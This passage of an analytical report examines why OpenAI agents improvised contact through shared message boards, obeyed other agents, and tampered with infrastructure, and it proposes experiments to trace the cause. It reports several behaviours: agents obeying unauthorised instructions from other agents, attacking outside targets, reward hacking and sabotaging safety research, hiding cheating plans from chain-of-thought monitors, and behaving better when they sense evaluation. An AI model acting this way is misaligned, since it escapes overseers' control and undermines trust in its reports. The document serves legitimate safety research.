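OpenAI is the only source for how the behaviour arose in training. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and that this might explain why the agents followed requests from the board. They recorded the remark but couldn't pursue it, because it fell outside the seven questions they had agreed with the company to investigate.

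The investigators also couldn't test the idea on the deactivated model, which OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use either. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI then removed from their report some context about how it had trained and used the model. Readers therefore lack some of the information most relevant to judging the training explanation.

The outside investigation doesn't confirm OpenAI's account, although the two reports appeared on the same day. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI drew partly on their findings for its own report.

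The investigation's independence is also open to question. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of their drafts as well as on confidential details. The investigators acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in writing and editing.

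In their defence, Wijk and colleagues disclosed all this and stand by their conclusions. They also persuaded OpenAI to supply far more complete data than it had first offered, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. These concerns matter for their account of July, but much less for the origin of the behaviour, on which the investigators reached no conclusion.

OpenAI could test its explanation by repeating a training run without the collaboration tool, an experiment known as an ablation. It reports no such experiment in either of its August accounts. Its evidence is a retrospective review of training records, the two curves and its researchers' judgement. The review covered millions of attempts, but more records of the same training can't show what would have happened under different training.

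### How well each step holds up

OpenAI's models probably made their first improvised contacts partly because they generalised from training with the collaboration tool. OpenAI had trained them to cooperate, and they then cooperated where it hadn't intended and trusted strangers much as they would have trusted partners. It is much less certain that the behaviour depended on this training. An agent that was stuck and knew how people ask one another for help might have left the same note in May without it, and reports of similar boards at other companies suggest that OpenAI's tool was at most one of several possible sources. OpenAI says it "believes" the behaviour generalised from the tool, and that wording expresses about the right level of confidence.

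The claim about reinforcement is somewhat more credible. OpenAI had little reason to invent a finding that its own rewards encouraged misconduct, and an outcome reward would reinforce exchanges that bring in a correct answer. So reward probably made some forms of contact more common. But the published curves can't show how much of the rise it caused, and the flat overall rate suggests that it didn't simply make the agents communicate more.

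For the internal model, the most convincing part of the explanation is the carry-over from training to July, because the model trained while the first board existed and started new boards within about a day of the evaluations resuming. It is fair to call this carry-over "likely" too. Training doesn't explain the scale of what followed, which also depended on unsolvable tasks, very large budgets and a store that every agent could write to.

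## What would change the behaviour, and what would that reveal about its origin?

A fix that stops agents from contacting one another can also reveal why they did it, but only if the developer changes one thing at a time. Since the July incident, OpenAI has changed its training data, rewards and security together. Its next major model behaved much better in OpenAI's tests, but the published results don't show which change caused the improvement.

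### Changing the instructions

In the preliminary experiments described earlier, the Codex harness and system prompt could cut infrastructure tampering to less than one per cent of its baseline rate. In its August blog post, OpenAI instead reports a more than 100-fold drop under ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, and its technical report contains both figures. These may be two experiments with similar results or one experiment under two names. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of attempts, and the phrase "can drop" suggests a best case rather than an average.

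The same weights behaved differently under different instructions, so the tampering depends on context. Training may still have played a part, because it can teach a model to do something only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced such a behaviour by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and code with hidden security flaws. When the flawed code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive in ways its developers wouldn't want. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when the system prompt asked for answers in a code format like the one in the training data.

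Something similar could explain OpenAI's result. The sparse prompts OpenAI uses for research models may resemble the training tasks in which agents earned reward by probing their surroundings. The Codex prompt also includes an instruction to stay within bounds, so the drop could come from that, from the unfamiliar setting or from the different tools. Adding only the instruction to the research harness would help separate these explanations.

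OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model, released in September 2026, difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The change in wording reduced the rate about 30-fold.

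Both results concern attacks or tampering, and collaboration might respond differently. An agent that leaves a note in a folder it is allowed to use hasn't compromised anything. In internal testing, OpenAI noticed that agents working for the same user in the same Codex harness communicated with one another, but its published tests don't measure this communication. So a production harness may nearly eliminate tampering without stopping agents from contacting each other. OpenAI could test this by counting messages between agents in the same comparison.

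OpenAI has also said, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Even if that is right, blocking an action doesn't explain why the model attempted it.

### Changing the training

To find out where the habit came from, researchers need a standard test for it. They could give a trained model tasks to do alone, with no collaboration tool but with an empty folder that other agents can read, and count how often it tries to contact them. A second version could start with one request already in the folder, because OpenAI's agents seem to have joined message boards much more readily than they started them.

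The table shows what four experiments should find if a single origin accounts for most of the behaviour.

| Experiment | Learned from the collaboration tool | Strengthened by reward for improvised contact | Learned from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the RL run without multi-agent tasks | Contact becomes rare | Contact still grows, but from fewer first attempts | Little change |
| Repeat the run without shared storage | Little change | Contact stays near its starting rate | Little change |
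| Test successive checkpoints on an empty folder | Contact rises with multi-agent training | Contact rises after it begins to earn reward | Contact is present from the start |
| Give the model the same folder before RL | Little contact | Little contact | Contact is already present |

The last two experiments can't separate the effects of the collaboration tool from those of reward for improvised contact if both act during the same training run. To separate them, researchers need to change the training itself.

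In the new runs, researchers should replace the multi-agent tasks with an equal number of solo tasks, so that every model gets the same amount of training. They should also replace the shared folder with private ones. If they only removed it, agents would lose their external memory as well as their contact with others, and the model might never learn to write notes.

Because the origins can combine, the most informative design would vary the multi-agent tasks and the shared folder together. It needs four training runs, or preferably several of each. Suppose the finished models all take the same test and try to make contact at these invented rates:

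| | Trained with private folders | Trained with a shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Solo tasks only | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Some multi-agent tasks | 1% | 8% |

With private folders, improvised contact can't earn any reward during training, so the rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent when multi-agent tasks are added would be evidence that the habit generalised from those tasks. Sharing the folder triples the rate in models trained only on solo tasks, but raises it eightfold in models also trained on multi-agent tasks. That pattern would support OpenAI's account that the habit generalised and was then reinforced. If the rate instead depended only on whether the folder was shared, the collaboration tool would have contributed little to the behaviour.

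Detecting rates this low requires large tests. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 attempts produce one case on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. With 10,000 attempts, researchers would expect about 10 cases at that rate and about 100 at 1 per cent.

Testing checkpoints would be much cheaper for OpenAI because it wouldn't have to train anything. OpenAI has stopped using the internal model but says it moved the checkpoints to restricted storage. If it still has checkpoints from throughout the run, it could test them in a properly isolated setting.

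*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) is a precedent for this approach. It measured a precursor of reward hacking on coding problems at every saved checkpoint, then asked the same checkpoints questions unrelated to code. The precursor explained 77 per cent of the variation in misaligned answers between checkpoints. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate anyway, so the paper also looked at timing, and found that the precursor appeared about 45 training steps before misaligned answers increased. Timing is better evidence than correlation alone, although a common cause could affect one measure sooner than the other. A similar test for collaboration would check whether contact begins to earn reward in training before agents start to seek it in an empty folder.

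### What outsiders could test

Outsiders could run all four experiments on open models. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) changed the behaviour of the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B with RL runs of only 24 steps on 103 coding problems, repeating each run four or five times. A group with a similar budget could use a smaller model and replace the coding problems with tasks that reward cooperation.

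The hardest part would be knowing what the model had learned before the experiment. A downloaded model may already have been trained on transcripts of cooperating agents, so if it contacted other agents before RL, it wouldn't necessarily have learned to do so from human text. OLMo-3 would be a better choice than most because its makers released every stage of its training, which would let researchers search for such transcripts. But a small model may not understand that another agent could read its notes, so a lack of contact would reveal little about frontier models. If the model did make contact, the experiment would show one way the habit can arise, but not that OpenAI's models acquired it that way.

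Only OpenAI can settle the question for its own models, unless it gives outsiders access. Soon after the company disclosed the incident, METR proposed such access for serious incidents in general. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and search their training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see what changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had only six days, and the scope of their work did not include the company's planned remedies.

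### Changing what the training prompt says

The closest experiment on this kind of generalisation concerns reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used RL to train models in coding environments where cheating earned reward. According to Jose and Stastny, the models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging AI safety research. When the system prompt during training described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow.

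Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect on Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for the 103 coding problems so that correct programs would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. They then measured misalignment with an automated audit and two workplace scenarios in which the model could act against people. The average scores of the models that cheated ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. Models trained with a prompt that called cheating acceptable also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that never learned to.

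The researchers also trained models in a version of the environment where the ways to cheat didn't work. Those models did not become more misaligned, so RL on coding problems alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. A training run without shared storage would be a similar control for collaboration, because the behaviour would have no chance to earn reward.

The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. In fine-tuning experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a later prompt resembled the training prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Inoculation may therefore confine a habit to certain contexts instead of preventing it.

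A similar experiment could test whether collaboration generalises from OpenAI's tool. Developers would train two models on the same team tasks with the same rewards, but tell only one of them that it should cooperate because it has a collaboration tool, and should work alone when it doesn't. If that model later improvised contact with other agents less often on solo tasks than the other model did, the result would support OpenAI's account and suggest an easy remedy.

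### The causes OpenAI's remedies address

OpenAI's August documents list several changes to training. Each best suits one possible cause of the behaviour and should have a recognisable effect if that cause was important.

| Remedy | Cause it would address | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | Trust carried over from cooperative training | Agents may still read others' messages but stop obeying them |
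| Reward agents for stopping safely on broken tasks | Persistence on impossible tasks | Contact falls most on tasks with no solution |
| Grade how agents complete a task, as well as the result | Reward for improvised contact | Contact stops growing during RL |
| Set thresholds for intervening in training runs | Growth during RL | Serious cases stop rising after an intervention |
| Add safety material to pretraining data | Habits that precede RL | Contact is rarer before RL begins |

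Grading the method can remove the incentive for improvised contact, but only if the grader notices enough of it. In the earlier calculation, a behaviour that raised the expected reward by D grew in proportion to p(1−p)D. Suppose a grader detects a share q of improvised contacts and subtracts a penalty c each time. Growth is then proportional to

p(1−p)(D − qc)

If contact raises the expected reward by 0.2 and the penalty is 0.5, the grader must catch more than 40 per cent of cases to make contact less common. A grader that catches fewer only slows the growth. The penalty also does little about contact that the model learned elsewhere and that earns no reward, unless it applies to that contact too.

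OpenAI's intervention thresholds depend on severity and determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the run or waits until the next run. Severity is a sensible basis because the total rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, so a threshold based on that rate might never have triggered.

Adding safety material to pretraining is harder to assess, because a model can learn to endorse a rule without generalising from it as its developers hoped. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then agreed with that view when asked directly and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat through RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than in any run without the documents. The researchers suggest the documents failed because the model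 already associated cheating with bad behaviour. Synthetic documents did steer the model when they linked two ideas it hadn't previously associated. A model's answer about whether it should contact other agents is therefore poor evidence of whether it will.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's alignment improvements range from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading of its behaviour during RL. Astra's system card includes two comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol that are directly relevant to contact between agents.

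In one test, the agent has a browsing task but no internet access. It can reach a simulated message board with posts that encourage it to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. Both models found the board in at least 97.5 per cent of attempts, as OpenAI intended. Sol engaged with it in 84 per cent of attempts and followed its instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions.

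Astra was less likely than Sol to engage with the board, and less likely to obey the instructions once it had. If it had obeyed as often as Sol after engaging, it would have followed the instructions in about 17 per cent of attempts, but it followed them less often than that. This suggests that developers can change agents' trust separately from their interest in other agents, as one would expect from training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. But OpenAI had also trained Astra more generally to resist malicious instructions in web pages and other outside material. If that general training explains the result, the trust that agents showed in July may have been ordinary obedience to text, with no special connection to cooperative training. Training one model to resist instructions in web pages and another to distrust other agents would help show which explanation is right.

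The test may also exaggerate the gap between the models. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke unwanted contact, and if OpenAI used Sol to choose the revisions, the test would be especially likely to provoke such contact from Sol.

Astra also seems better at admitting that a task is broken. In a test where the search tool didn't work, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra at maximum reasoning effort. This is encouraging for safe stopping as a remedy, although the test measured honesty in the final answer, not whether the agent stops looking for another way to do the task. AISI's tests were less reassuring on that point. Astra often asked the user for permission before acting outside its task, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies, in some cases even when it had recognised them as automated. One of the July agents made a similar mistake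 when it treated another agent's GO message as authorisation.

Astra may also behave better in tests because it recognises them. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. For similar reasons, the AI publication Transformer called OpenAI's claim that Astra was the world's most aligned model irresponsible. AISI's simulation had a related weakness, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real.

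### When visible reasoning becomes less informative

OpenAI's other comparison uses the models' chains of thought. On problems very similar to those in the July incident, 43 per cent of a sample of Sol's attempts included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. Under 4 per cent of Astra's did, and in 0.2 per cent it arguably tried to make contact.

A behaviour may decline less than the visible reasoning about it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for revealing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without stating the plan. Similarly, a developer who penalises agents for thinking about one another could remove the evidence of contact between them without stopping the contact.

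Later results suggest that visible reasoning can become less informative even without such a penalty. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its chain of thought, yet Astra became better at controlling what it wrote there during RL. When OpenAI asked models to follow rules about the form or wording of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

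Astra also tends to write shorter chains of thought that omit more of what an observer would need to understand its behaviour. Some of the fall from 43 to under 4 per cent could therefore be due to what Astra doesn't write down. This problem affects the message-board comparison less because that comparison records what the agents did.

The same problem affects research into origins, because a monitor that reads chains of thought, like the one OpenAI used to measure contact during training, could undercount contact in newer models. For the experiments described above, researchers would do better to record what each agent writes to the shared folder, whether another agent reads it, and how both agents score.
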